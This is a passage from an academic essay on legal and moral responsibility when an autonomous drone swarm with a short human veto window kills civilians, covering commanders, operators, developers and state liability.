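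If the law requires that supervision, the commander has to plan for losing it. Miller says a supervised weapon may need a setting for what it does when the enemy cuts the link, and that the setting should be to stop attacking. If the weapon has no such setting and nobody can protect the link, the commander should plan as though there were no supervisor. In Variant D the link is slow but still works, so a drone that stops only when it loses the signal completely would carry on and hit the minibus. To prevent that, the drone would also have to stop when the delay becomes too long for a veto.

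Vuletić is less confident that the existing doctrine is adequate. He thinks that even the broadest reading of "should have known" applies only if the commander broke a duty that a court can identify objectively, such as by using an insufficiently tested system or giving it to badly trained staff. It would not cover a commander who took every necessary step but whose weapon killed civilians anyway.

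He therefore proposes a new and less serious international crime of endangering civilians with autonomous weapons. It would cover a commander with the power to choose the weapon who deploys it where there are civilians, if it then causes death, severe injury or the destruction of civilian property. The prosecution would have to show that the commander accepted the danger or should have recognised it, but not that the commander foresaw the actual harm or intended to hit the minibus. As he words it, though, the offence might also catch a commander who gave the operator plenty of time and checked every part of the system, since almost any battlefield has some civilians nearby. It would be fairer if the prosecution also had to show that the commander neglected an available safeguard.

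### When the operator's innocence protects the commander

The launch commander is clearly the operator's superior, so there is no need to treat a drone as a soldier. But the doctrine still requires the operator to have committed a crime.

Variant A meets that requirement in a court that punishes omissions, because the operator recognised the minibus and let the strike pass. A launch commander can hardly intervene within ten seconds, so the case against the commander would depend on earlier warnings. For example, the operator may have let two strikes on civilian cars pass the week before, and the commander may have left the operator at the console. A commander who learned only afterwards what the operator had done would still have to punish the operator or report the matter, and could become liable by hiding the log.

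In Variant B, the operator's carelessness isn't a war crime at the ICC, so the commander isn't responsible for one there, however poor the supervision was. A court that accepts recklessness as enough for a war crime might reach a different result if the operator knew of the risk.

In Variant C, the operator is innocent because nobody could review twelve targets in ten seconds. Spadaro says that if a weapon's autonomy prevents the operator from having the required mental element, the operator's superior isn't responsible under the doctrine. The same must be true if the operator had no capacity to act. Shortening the window therefore makes it easier for the operator to show that review was impossible, and harder to convict the commander as a superior. Under the doctrine, a commander could be guilty after giving a malicious operator two minutes but not after giving a conscientious operator ten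 seconds.

Buchan and Tsagourias offer a possible solution, since they require only a wrongful act by the subordinate, but it is doubtful that the operator in Variant C committed one. An omission is normally an offence only if the person was able to act, so an operator who couldn't act doesn't need an excuse. German lawyers mostly treat a collision of equal duties as a justification, and Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a superior isn't liable for failing to prevent a justified act.

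The prosecutor would have a subordinate's crime to rely on if the operator ignored a duty to abort all twelve strikes and had the required guilty mind. But that means convicting the overloaded operator to reach the officer who caused the overload, which seems backwards.

Some lawyers would change the doctrine so that it no longer requires a guilty subordinate. Spadaro objects that this would make whoever is nominally in control liable as a superior every time, regardless of personal fault. She would rather ensure that a human has enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible, which would also supply the subordinate's crime that the doctrine now requires. Her approach doesn't resolve cases where a swarm has already flown without such control.

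### Charging the commander directly

The commander also personally ordered an attack with a safeguard that couldn't work. A direct charge for this doesn't depend on the operator's guilt. It also avoids the dispute about omissions, because ordering thirty drones into the air is plainly an act.

Ohlin supports this approach with a theory from the trials of Nazi officials. An Israeli court found that Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to death camps, had driven the machine and was not just a cog in it. The German scholar Claus Roxin developed this into a general theory that people who control an organisation commit its crimes themselves if its members are replaceable and carry out their orders as a matter of course. Ohlin argues that this describes a commander with an autonomous weapon rather well. The theory requires only that the person in charge decides whether the crime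 happens, so it can apply even when the weapon chooses its targets, since Eichmann's officials had discretion too.

Many legal systems used to apply this kind of liability only if the person carrying out the crime was innocent, like a child whom an adult sends to steal. German courts dropped that condition in 1988. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, someone can commit a crime through another person "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible", so the operator's guilt doesn't matter for this charge. The operator in Variant C is, if anything, the innocent instrument that the older rule required.

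A defence lawyer could object that a drone isn't "another person", but if it is only a weapon, the commander who launched it committed the act directly, as with a missile. Ohlin cites Marco Sassòli, who compares the commander of a robot to one who tells a pilot to bomb a military headquarters that turns out to be a kindergarten. The commander has to answer for that instruction, whether or not the pilot did anything wrong.

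The comparison also shows how the charge can fail. Like Colonel Klein at Kunduz, a commander who honestly believed the building was a headquarters lacks the intent for a war crime. The launch commander wanted to destroy troop carriers, so a conviction at the ICC is unlikely unless the commander was practically certain that the swarm would also attack civilians. The prosecution has a better chance in a court that accepts recklessness for AP I's crimes. Manslaughter and neglect of duty may be the most realistic charges for the commander.

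Setting a useless veto window may also breach the precautions required by Article 57, but that breach isn't itself a war crime, so the prosecutor still has to prove the commander's state of mind.

### What the commander knew about the window

Recklessness depends on what the commander knew before launch and how serious the danger looked. An investigator would look for evidence on these points:

- *Time.* The commander knew how long a proper review took and how much of the ten seconds the link would use up. Training results or earlier link logs could show this.
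- *Announcements.* The commander expected more announcements than one person could review, at least in bursts.
- *Staffing.* The commander knew that only one operator would be at the console, and whether that person also had other work or had already been on watch for hours.
- *Errors and civilians.* The commander knew that the software made mistakes and that civilian vehicles used the area.
- *Reliance on the veto.* The commander knew that the software wasn't good enough to verify targets without a human check.

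It is easy to overlook whether the attack relied on the operator's veto to verify targets. If the software could verify them without the operator, the commander may have had no reason to think that a short window made the attack unlawful.

The expected number of announcements can be misleading because it doesn't show how close together they will arrive. Suppose the staff expected sixty in an hour. At eight seconds each, reviews would occupy the operator for 480 seconds, or only about 13% of the hour. But if the announcements arrive at random, about one gap in ten is shorter than six seconds, so five or six times in the hour the operator couldn't fully review both targets in time, even with no link delay. If the software is right 92% of the time, about one misidentified target would get through every two hours, even if the operator caught every error among the targets they reviewed. Real announcements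 would probably bunch more than this, because military vehicles often travel together.

Few commanders would do this calculation themselves, and a court shouldn't assume that they had. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022) reports that experts disagree about how much users must know. Some think complex weapons require a deeper technical understanding, while others think it is enough to know what effects the weapon will have in the particular attack. The paper adds that users may assume that those who tested the weapon and wrote its manual acted in good faith.

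If the manual states that one operator can supervise thirty drones with a ten-second window, a commander on a first mission has a fairly good defence. The defence would be weaker if the manual allowed this only in empty desert and the commander sent the swarm over a busy road. Experts whom Bo and colleagues cite suggest that using a weapon outside the conditions approved in its legal review can help to prove intent or knowledge. Even a commander who doesn't understand machine learning can also see that an operator can't fit twelve eight-second reviews into ten seconds.

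Experience also weakens the defence. Miller argues that a weapon's unexpected behaviour is unforeseeable only the first time. That seems slightly too strict, since two accidents may have unrelated causes, but it fits a window that was too short on the last mission and hasn't changed since. An operator's complaint that half the announcements had expired unread would be strong evidence that the commander knew about the problem. A commander who received that complaint and launched again with the same settings accepted a risk the operator had described.

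The commander could still have had a good reason to take the risk, such as a friendly platoon in immediate danger. A prosecutor would have to show that there was a safer way to fly the mission or that it could have waited.

### What the commander could have done

The table compares the main options. The figures assume that each review takes eight seconds. The figures for Variant C also assume no link delay, and the figures for Variant D assume a delay of six seconds in each direction.

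| Measure | Variant C: twelve announcements at once | Variant D: slow link | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer drones | Helps if fewer targets then come up together | No help | A slower search |
| A longer window | One operator needs about 96 seconds | About 21 seconds allows a review and a veto | Moving targets may escape |
| More operators | Twelve with a ten-second window, or four with thirty seconds | No help | Trained people are scarce |
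| One announcement at a time | The operator reviews each target in turn | No help | Later targets have to wait |
| Hold fire by default | Unreviewed targets survive | The minibus survives unless the operator approves the strike | Jamming can stop every attack |
| A smaller area or quieter hours | Fewer civilian vehicles at risk | The same | The swarm may miss the enemy |

Holding fire by default is the only setting that reliably protects the minibus in both variants, provided the operator doesn't approve the strike by mistake. But it would give up the speed that armed forces want from a veto system. If the software allows, a commander can use different settings for different parts of the mission. The swarm could wait for approval near a road with civilian traffic and strike by default among enemy positions at the front.

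Combining measures often takes fewer resources than relying on one. Twelve operators for one swarm would be impractical in most units, but four operators with a thirty-second window could each review three targets. Announcing targets one at a time might need no extra staff if the drones can keep circling.

Under the Bemba standard, the commander doesn't have to adopt every measure in the table, only a combination that could reasonably be expected to protect civilians with the people and equipment available. The standard comes from command responsibility, but it is also a sensible guide to what a court can expect of a commander on a direct charge. Someone else may have made some of these choices. A brigade headquarters may have assigned only one operator, or the manufacturer may have fixed the window at ten seconds. The launch commander could then argue that they decided only whether to fly.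 A court would still have to consider that decision, including whether the commander could have refused or asked for a different weapon.

### The commander in Variants C and D

In Variant C, the case against the commander depends mainly on whether the burst of announcements was foreseeable. Sending the swarm to look for a column of vehicles makes a burst very likely, so one operator with ten seconds is an obviously inadequate check. If the area also had civilian traffic and the mission wasn't urgent, a manslaughter charge would be reasonable, and a war crime charge might succeed where recklessness is enough. If intelligence suggested a few scattered vehicles and twelve appeared together, the commander may have made no mistake that deserves punishment.

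A manslaughter charge also needs proof that better planning would have saved the passengers. That is easy to prove if the minibus was obvious in the image, because an operator with enough time would have vetoed the strike. If it was a grey smudge, the operator might have made the same mistake even with a longer window. The prosecutor would then have to argue that the commander shouldn't have sent the swarm there at all.

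Variant D can be a stronger case against the commander than Variant C, because the overloaded operator in Variant C still has a one-in-twelve chance of reviewing the minibus, while in Variant D no veto can arrive in time. If the link was already that slow before launch, the swarm had no human check, whatever the console displayed. A commander who knew this needed the same justification for launching the swarm as for launching a weapon that nobody could stop.

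If the enemy began jamming only after take-off, the launch itself may have been faultless. The investigator would then ask whether the commander had expected jamming and which setting they had chosen for a slow link. A commander who knew that the link was getting worse could also have ordered the operator to abort the mission early. A commander whom neither the operator nor the equipment had warned would have a much better defence.

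## Whether the operator deserves blame when review was impossible

A court would probably acquit the operator in Variant C, who faced twelve announcements in ten seconds, and the operator in Variant D, whose radio link was too slow for any veto. The passengers' families may still blame the operators, and the operators may blame themselves. An acquittal wouldn't prove any of them wrong, because a conviction requires a defined offence and proof beyond reasonable doubt, which moral blame doesn't.

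### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for a harm only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or could have found out, what was at stake. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies both conditions to people who oversee machines. Someone supervising a drone that crashes is responsible only if they caused or contributed to the crash, and understood why it was happening and how to prevent it.

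In Variant D the operator may recognise the minibus immediately but has no control over the engagement. In Variant C the veto works, but the operator doesn't know which of the twelve targets to veto.

The operator in Variant C does know that eleven targets are going unchecked, though, and could stop most or all of the strikes without reviewing them. The unit's orders matter less to moral blame for not doing so than they do to the legal duty. If the targets were parked trucks, an operator who let the strikes pass took a serious risk with other people's lives for very little gain. They deserve some blame, even if their orders reserved the abort-all for emergencies, but not much, because ten seconds is hardly enough time to work out that one's orders are wrong. If the trucks were firing on a friendly platoon, people might have died whatever the operator did, and it would be harsh to blame the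 operator for either choice.

### Failing to veto and failing to try

In *Ability and Responsibility* (1978), the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen defends the principle that a person is morally responsible for failing to do something only if they could have done it. He imagines seeing a robbery from his window, thinking of calling the police and deciding not to get involved. Unknown to him, every telephone in the city is out of order. He argues that he wouldn't be responsible for failing to call the police, though he may be responsible for failing to try.

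John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza discuss a similar example, called "Sharks", in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). John is walking along a beach and sees a child drowning. He thinks he could easily save the child, but he can't be bothered and walks on. He doesn't know that sharks in the water would have killed him before he reached the child. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that John isn't responsible for failing to save the child. We can still blame him for deciding not to try.

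The operator who recognises the minibus in Variant D and decides not to veto, unaware that the link is too slow, is in almost the same position. This operator is to blame for choosing to let the passengers die, which is about the worst choice anyone could make at that console, but not for the deaths themselves. The operator in Variant A is to blame for the deaths too, and the two differ only by luck.

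It is harder to judge an operator in Variant C who never sees the minibus, but who would have let the strike pass even with plenty of time. Suppose they had told a colleague that they never veto anything. Unlike John, who made a decision about a particular child, this operator made no decision about the minibus because they never opened its image. Blaming them for the deaths because of what they would have done seems unfair, since many people would behave badly in situations they never meet. But they deserve blame for taking a post that exists to stop bad strikes with no intention of stopping any, and their superiors should take them off the console.

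Van Inwagen's principle has a well-known difficulty. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible even if they couldn't have done otherwise. In one common version of his example, a scientist has secretly put a device in a man's brain that will make him commit a murder if he hesitates. He doesn't hesitate, the device never switches on, and he seems fully to blame. If the man is responsible, it is not obvious why John isn't.

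Fischer and Ravizza answer that a person is responsible for an outcome only if it depends in the right way on what they do. The murder victim dies because of what the murderer does, while the child would have drowned whatever John did. Philip Swenson argued in 2015 that the two kinds of case are too alike for opposite verdicts. If he is right, one verdict must change. Changing the verdict on John would mean blaming the operator in Variant D for deaths that no veto could have prevented, which seems harder to accept than changing the verdict on the murderer in the brain-device case.

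### When nobody seems to be to blame

If the operator isn't to blame for the deaths, perhaps no one is. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for machines in 2004. He argued that we hold makers and operators responsible for a machine because they control how it behaves. A machine that keeps learning while it works changes its own rules, so eventually nobody can predict its behavior well enough to be fairly blamed for it. The machine can't be blamed either, because it isn't a moral agent.

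Robert Sparrow extended the argument to weapons in 2007. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) retells his main example, in which an AI-directed aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Sparrow considers blaming the engineers, the commander and the machine, and rejects all three. Schieman writes in *The Soldier's Share* that Sparrow concludes such weapons break the moral rules of warfare, which require someone to properly bear responsibility for an unjustified killing.

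An operator who can't review a swarm's targets isn't really selecting them, so the power to veto doesn't give the operator control. Sparrow sees no new ethical problem with self-guided weapons as long as a human operator selects the targets, but a veto without review doesn't meet that condition.

Schieman replies that a weapon without moral understanding is a tool, and that soldiers and commanders have always shared responsibility for killing in war. He discusses Steven Green, an American soldier who raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl in Iraq and killed her parents and sister. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. His superiors share the blame for leaving him on duty, but this doesn't make Green less to blame. Schieman thinks commanders can likewise be to blame for using a weapon when they should know it can't tell whom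 it is permitted to kill.

Sparrow could fairly reply that Green's superiors had plenty of warnings, whereas the gap concerns failures that nobody could foresee. But this doesn't describe Variants C and D very well. Whoever planned the mission could often have foreseen the overload, and a test could have revealed a link that was already slow. If the burst of targets or the jamming really was unforeseeable, the deaths look more like an accident, and we don't usually think there is a responsibility gap when people die in an accident for which nobody is to blame. Sparrow's aircraft is different because it bombed the soldiers deliberately, while the swarm mistook a minibus for a troop carrier.

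### The person nearest the machine

People may blame the operator long before they conclude that nobody is responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

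*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes Elish's explanation of how the pilot came to be blamed after an air crash. The autopilot hadn't malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so "the only possible malfunction, systemically, is the human pilot". It also gives the example of a nurse who takes the blame for not noticing that a medical chatbot had recommended an unsuitable drug.

An inquiry into the minibus strike could also easily blame the operator, because the recognition software met its specification, the drones followed their rules, and the only irregularity in the log is a missing veto beside the operator's name. Variant D is the clearest example, because the veto button gives the impression that someone was in control when nobody was.

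The main weakness of Elish's idea is that it describes who gets blamed but not who deserves to be. The Uber safety driver in Arizona took most of the legal consequences of a badly run test programme, but she was also looking down when she should have been watching the road. An operator can therefore take blame that belongs to others and still deserve some. The idea is more useful as a warning to investigators. If they blame only the person at the console, they should be able to name something that person could have done.

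### Agreeing to carry the responsibility

Critics might say that nobody forced the operator to take the role. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard develop a related idea in *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). They think people can close the responsibility gap by accepting responsibility for what such a weapon does, as long as the attribution is fair and they accept it as a judgement of their own character. Because the weapon is unpredictable, anyone who accepts this responsibility takes a "moral gambit", hoping the weapon will behave as expected and agreeing to answer for it if it doesn't.

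This gambit would give the families somebody to hold responsible. It also fits how we treat people in some other roles, such as a minister who resigns over a mistake made deep inside the department. But Taddeo and Blanchard allow it only for non-lethal weapons, so their argument is a better reason not to field the swarm than to blame its operator.

Consent is also a problem, because a soldier who refuses a post may face punishment, and acceptance under that threat counts for little. Even a volunteer can't become blameworthy just by agreeing to serve, any more than an innocent person becomes guilty by signing a confession. Agreeing to a role does seem to create duties, but they are duties to do the job carefully and to answer questions afterwards. An operator can deserve blame for failing in those duties, but not merely for having accepted the post.

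A better argument is that the operator is to blame for an earlier choice, just as courts blame drivers for choosing to drive when they knew they were unfit. An operator who had watched half the announcements expire unread on earlier missions knew to expect the same on the next one.

The philosopher Manuel Vargas objected in 2005 that tracing often fails because the person couldn't have foreseen where the earlier choice would lead. His objection applies to an operator on a first mission, who had only the manual to go on, but not to one who had seen the announcements expire. If that second operator kept quiet because they didn't care, they deserve blame. As with John, this is true even if a report would have changed nothing, though in that case they are to blame only for staying quiet, not for the deaths.

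Tracing responsibility will often not lead to the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that humans control such a system only if at least one person among those who design and deploy it meets two conditions. That person can understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and also understands that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of it. They doubt that military commanders currently meet either condition. An operator who took over the screen halfway through the mission is even less likely to meet them.

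### Sharing the blame

Seumas Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, denies that there is a moral responsibility gap. Miller thinks people who act together are jointly responsible for what they do. If a soldier reports a man burying a bomb, analysts study the drone video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires, they killed the man together. Similarly, politicians and commanders who deploy an autonomous weapon are responsible for unjust deaths if they knew or should have known that it was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share this responsibility.

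Seumas Miller discusses a warship under attack by a squadron of aircraft, with no civilians nearby. The ship's defences select and fire at targets automatically, after a built-in delay, very like a veto window, that lets a human override them. Miller holds the operator morally responsible for failing to override the system when required, because overriding it is practically possible. He doesn't require the operator to make a separate judgement about each attacker.

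The reason he gives for blaming the operator also excuses the operator in Variant D, who had no such practical possibility. Whether the operator in Variant C is to blame depends on what counts as an override. In the sense he prefers, an operator must be able to shut the weapon down or take control of it, and shutting it down must leave their side no worse off than if they had never switched it on. An abort-all would meet the last condition if the drones were hunting parked trucks, but it might not if the platoon had advanced because it was relying on the swarm. His warship example offers limited reassurance about unchecked targets, because there were no civilians for the system to hit.

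In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that one person's responsibility for a harm doesn't reduce anyone else's, so two people can each be fully answerable for it. They are replying to a common worry that responsibility shrinks as more people share it. If thirty people contributed to the strike, for example, each could say that their part was tiny.

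Joint responsibility need not make the operator guilty by association, as long as each member of the group must still meet the conditions of control and knowledge to be blamed. The group can then be to blame for a strike even if one of its members isn't. This seems the most convincing account of Variants C and D. Most of the blame falls on those who chose the staffing and the window when they had enough time and information to choose better. The operator shares the blame only for failing to do something they could have done, such as pausing the swarm or reporting the overload.

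### How responsible supervisors feel

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone pilots. In each trial they had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies, sometimes with civilians or allies at risk and sometimes with advice from an AI. Afterwards they rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100. The average was 69.1 with the AI and 75.2 without it. It was 70.8 when they had 4 seconds and 73.3 when they had 15.

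Both effects were small in absolute terms, at about 6 and 2.5 points on a 200-point scale. They count as statistically large (partial eta squared of .25 and .18) because the ratings shifted fairly consistently from person to person. Even with 4 seconds and an AI adviser, people felt mostly responsible. But they chose each attack themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how someone feels about a strike they only let pass. *Split-Second Decisions* describes a similar experiment in which the AI was sometimes obviously wrong. Cadets and officers again felt less responsible with the AI, especially under time pressure, but they seemed to adjust this feeling when its advice was wrong.

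Faas and colleagues tested how responsible supervisors feel when they have no real choice. They had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with seven seconds to pick an action in each. An AI left six, four, two or only one of the actions available. People with one action felt much less responsible than everyone else, but there was no clear difference between having two, four or six. By a standard conversion of the published test result, the number of options accounted for about 36% of the variation in people's ranked answers.

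In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. The participants then filled in the questionnaire about responsibility, so those who had a choice felt responsible just after a crash they couldn't have prevented. They were in John's position, except that they had tried. An operator in Variant D who sees a normal veto button may likewise feel responsible for deaths that no veto could have stopped. Faas and colleagues don't consider such pseudo-choices a basis for moral responsibility, and they warn designers against offering them.

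The launch commander may not feel responsible either. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (Oimann and Salatino, 2025) compares the idea of holding commanders responsible for autonomous weapons with psychological evidence. It cites experiments on human hierarchies in which both the person giving an order and the person carrying it out had a weaker sense that the outcome was their own doing. In other experiments, people felt more responsible when they gave the order to a robot than to a human. Oimann and Salatino conclude that a weak feeling of responsibility doesn't rule out holding commanders responsible, since we already do so when their subordinates are human. But they advise caution, because they think ethical rules shouldn't differ too much from how people experience their role.

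### Whom observers blame

If Elish is right, we should expect other people to blame the human more than the facts justify. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found something like this in four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a bank's two-member lending team that had made a harmful mistake, with nothing to indicate which member had caused it. They held a human team member more responsible if the other member was an AI than if it was another human, apparently because they thought the AI had less freedom to act on its own. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale (d = .24 to .71, or a quarter to nearly three quarters of the typical spread in answers). It appeared even when participants imagined being that human team member themselves.

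Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found that people held a human reviewer less responsible when an AI had done more of the work. Their 300 participants read about a legal decision that had gone wrong. When the AI had only searched documents, they rated the human's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7. When the AI had done most of the analysis and the human had mainly checked for obvious procedural errors, that rating fell to 3.87, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. The scenario accounted for about 39% of the variation in the ratings of the human. The two versions differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate which difference mattered. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a similar result for automated cars, partly explained by people's beliefs about how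 much control the human had.

The findings are compatible because the participants had different information. Liu and Li told participants how little the human reviewer could do, and the participants took this into account. Nyilasy and colleagues didn't specify the cause, and participants assumed that the human had been in charge. If that carries over to weapons, the public would judge the operator in Variant C quite differently depending on whether officials say that "the operator did not veto the strike" or that twelve announcements arrived in ten seconds.

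Blame that people first place on a machine can also end up with a human. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in invented cases of harm involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping with a cloned voice. About 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting, the jurors moved some of its share to the person using it or to the victim, rather than giving it all to the company that deployed the AI.

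The closest evidence on weapons comes from Kneer and Christen, who put Sparrow's example to people in the United States, Japan and Germany. According to Oimann and Salatino's summary, people held a commander who sent an autonomous aircraft at least as responsible as one who sent a human pilot. But they held that commander less responsible than the pilot in the human-piloted case, and many were willing to blame the weapon. An operator with a veto might attract the blame that would have gone to a pilot but did not shift to the commander, though the study had no such operator.

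The experiments can help an inquiry judge whether someone met the conditions for blame, for example whether a person in that seat would have understood that the decision was theirs. They can also help it avoid likely errors, above all the assumption that a human beside a machine must have been in control. But they don't show who deserves blame. Most people could be wrong about an operator, as they have been about many others accused of terrible things. Feeling less responsible also doesn't make an operator less responsible, since otherwise a state could free its operators from blame by designing a console that dulled their sense of responsibility.

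### Explanation, amends and regret

An operator who deserves no blame may still owe the victims' families an explanation. Baum and colleagues, building on Maximilian Kiener's work, distinguish blame from answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if others can rightly demand an explanation from them. They may respond by justifying what they did, admitting it was wrong but giving an excuse, denying that they caused the harm, or apologising. They deserve blame only if they can offer neither a justification nor an excuse.

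"Strict" answerability doesn't depend on fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't answer for a harm if the situation gave them no opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it. The reply is that a person who had no chance to prevent the harm when it happened may have had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type.

This applies most directly to the launch commander, because Baum and colleagues are writing about someone who sets the rules for an AI agent in advance, and the commander did that by choosing the area and the window. The operator had fewer precautions available and so has less to answer for. In Variant C they might say that they reviewed one target properly and had no time for others. In Variant D they can deny that their silence made any difference. They should still give a full account, because they may be the only witness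 to what the screen looked like. A log can show whose console received the announcement, but *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) rightly distinguishes tracing an action to someone from holding them accountable for it.

Making amends is a separate duty. Compensation is mainly a matter for the state, and it would be wrong to expect an operator to pay for harm caused by a review window that somebody else set. The operator can tell the families what happened, if the armed forces allow it, and press for a longer window so that it doesn't happen again. An operator who noticed the overload on earlier missions and kept quiet owes an apology for that as well.

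Regret doesn't require fault. Bernard Williams, in *Moral Luck* (1976), imagines a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams calls agent-regret, which a bystander won't. We would try to comfort him, but think worse of him if he got over it too quickly. The operator in Variant C is in a similar position, because the minibus was one of twelve images and they opened a different one. The comparison also works in Variant D if the operator launched the swarm. If they only took over the screen and then vetoed too late to matter, they are closer to a bystander, although they may not feel like one.

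An investigator can mistake regret for a confession. An operator who says "I should have stopped it" may be describing a real failure, or may feel regret without being at fault, as the lorry driver does. The link log and the announcement queue are better evidence of whether the operator failed.

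## What falls to the state, the developers and the rule-makers

The families of the minibus passengers may get an explanation from the operator, but compensation will normally have to come from the state. The state can owe it even if a court acquits the operator, the launch commander and everyone else. An international court would ask only whether the strike was the state's act and whether it broke one of the state's obligations.

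### Whether the strike was the state's act

Lawyers call the first of these questions attribution. The usual rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under Article 4, whatever a state's organs do, including its armed forces, counts as the state's conduct. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Article 91 of AP I adds that a party to a war is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". According to Gaeta, some commentators think this covers even what soldiers do in a private capacity. If the operator in Variant A let the passengers die out of personal hatred and against orders, the state would still be responsible.

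Boutin holds that attributing a breach to a state requires a human act or omission that caused it, which she sees as a difficulty when the weapon picks the target. If an operator can override the weapon, the conduct of the officials who authorised it meets this requirement. If nobody can intervene after launch, she thinks the link between the humans and the breach is too weak. She would then treat the weapon itself as acting under the state's direction and control, much as the law treats a militia that a state directs.

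Gaeta replies that attribution doesn't depend on causation. Roberto Ago, whose reports formed the basis of the Commission's rules, described attribution as a legal operation that has nothing to do with natural causes. A state can't physically act, so its acts are always those of people whom the law connects to it because of their functions. Gaeta also finds Boutin's cases inconsistent, because it is hard to see why the decision to field a weapon would be a close enough cause of a strike that an operator might have overridden but not of one that nobody could override.

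Gaeta's view seems right, and it matters most in Variant D, where the link is too slow for anyone to call the swarm back. Soldiers launched it as part of their work, so the strike is the state's act. Her view also helps in Variant B. A criminal court has to ask whether a veto would have saved the passengers, but attributing the operator's silence to the state doesn't require proof that it would have.

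### When a mistake is a breach

An act of the state isn't necessarily unlawful, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target breaks the ban on attacking civilians. Some think the targeting rules implicitly allow such mistakes, but Gaeta thinks a state that attacks civilians has broken the ban however understandable the error was. She points out that if the rule required fault, a claimant would have to prove what particular soldiers intended or neglected, which is always difficult.

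In her view, the strike on the minibus is a breach in all four variants. If the law does allow reasonable mistakes, the claim depends on whether the state took all feasible precautions, and a court would consider the conduct of its forces as a whole. In Variant C, the armed forces could probably have used a longer window or had the swarm announce one target at a time. The state would then be in breach even though no single person was careless enough to convict. Its defence is strongest in Variant D, if unexpected jamming began just before the strike and the software had an excellent record.

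The state might also plead force majeure, meaning an irresistible force or unforeseen event that made it materially impossible to comply. Gaeta doubts that an autonomous weapon's mistakes could easily meet the conditions. The plea also fails if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or if the state assumed the risk. A state that flies a swarm near an enemy with jammers has surely assumed the risk of a bad link.

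Evidence may be a bigger problem for claimants than law. States don't have to publish how they conduct attacks, and Gaeta warns that they could blame software whose workings nobody can explain. Under her argument, that excuse fails in principle, but a claimant still needs the logs that the state holds.

### What the state owes

A state responsible for a violation has to end it and make full reparation, and may also have to give assurances that it won't happen again. For the minibus, reparation would mean compensation and perhaps an official apology. An assurance might be a promise to lengthen the veto window or to have the swarm hold fire near roads. That would help the people who still live there more than money would.

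A state sometimes pays compensation even when nobody is convicted. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The United States prosecuted nobody and didn't admit liability. But in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, as part of a settlement of a case Iran had brought before the International Court of Justice.

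The passengers' government may not have a court that can hear its claim, and relatives who sue on their own behalf often have little success. In 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected claims over the 2009 Kunduz airstrike, holding that German official liability law doesn't apply to the army's combat operations abroad.

Crootof proposes "war torts" to improve on this. A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which the wrongdoer must pay even if they committed no crime. She argues that serious violations of IHL should make states liable in a similar way, alongside the criminal liability of individuals. For autonomous weapons she favours strict liability, so victims wouldn't have to prove anyone was at fault. The families in Variant C could then recover compensation without a court deciding whether the operator should have pressed abort-all or the commander should have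 foreseen the burst.

The main objection is that states would have to agree to this, and those most likely to field armed swarms would be volunteering to pay for accidents that often cost them nothing now. A rich state might also treat compensation as a running cost of the weapon. That worry seems less serious, because a state that pays for its mistakes at least has a reason to reduce them.

### Why developers are hard to prosecute

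The developers made several of the choices that led to the strike. They trained software that misidentifies a minibus as a troop carrier, allowed the system to present twelve targets at once, and designed it to strike unless the operator vetoed it. War crimes law still seldom applies to them. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and Gaeta points out that programmers usually work in peacetime, on a weapon that isn't yet linked to any particular war.

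Bo disagrees in a book chapter that Gaeta summarises. Bo argues that programmers partly decide how a weapon will comply with IHL and how it will behave once somebody activates it, so they keep significant control while others use it. They could therefore be responsible for war crimes if they could understand and foresee the risk that the weapon's use would result in such crimes.

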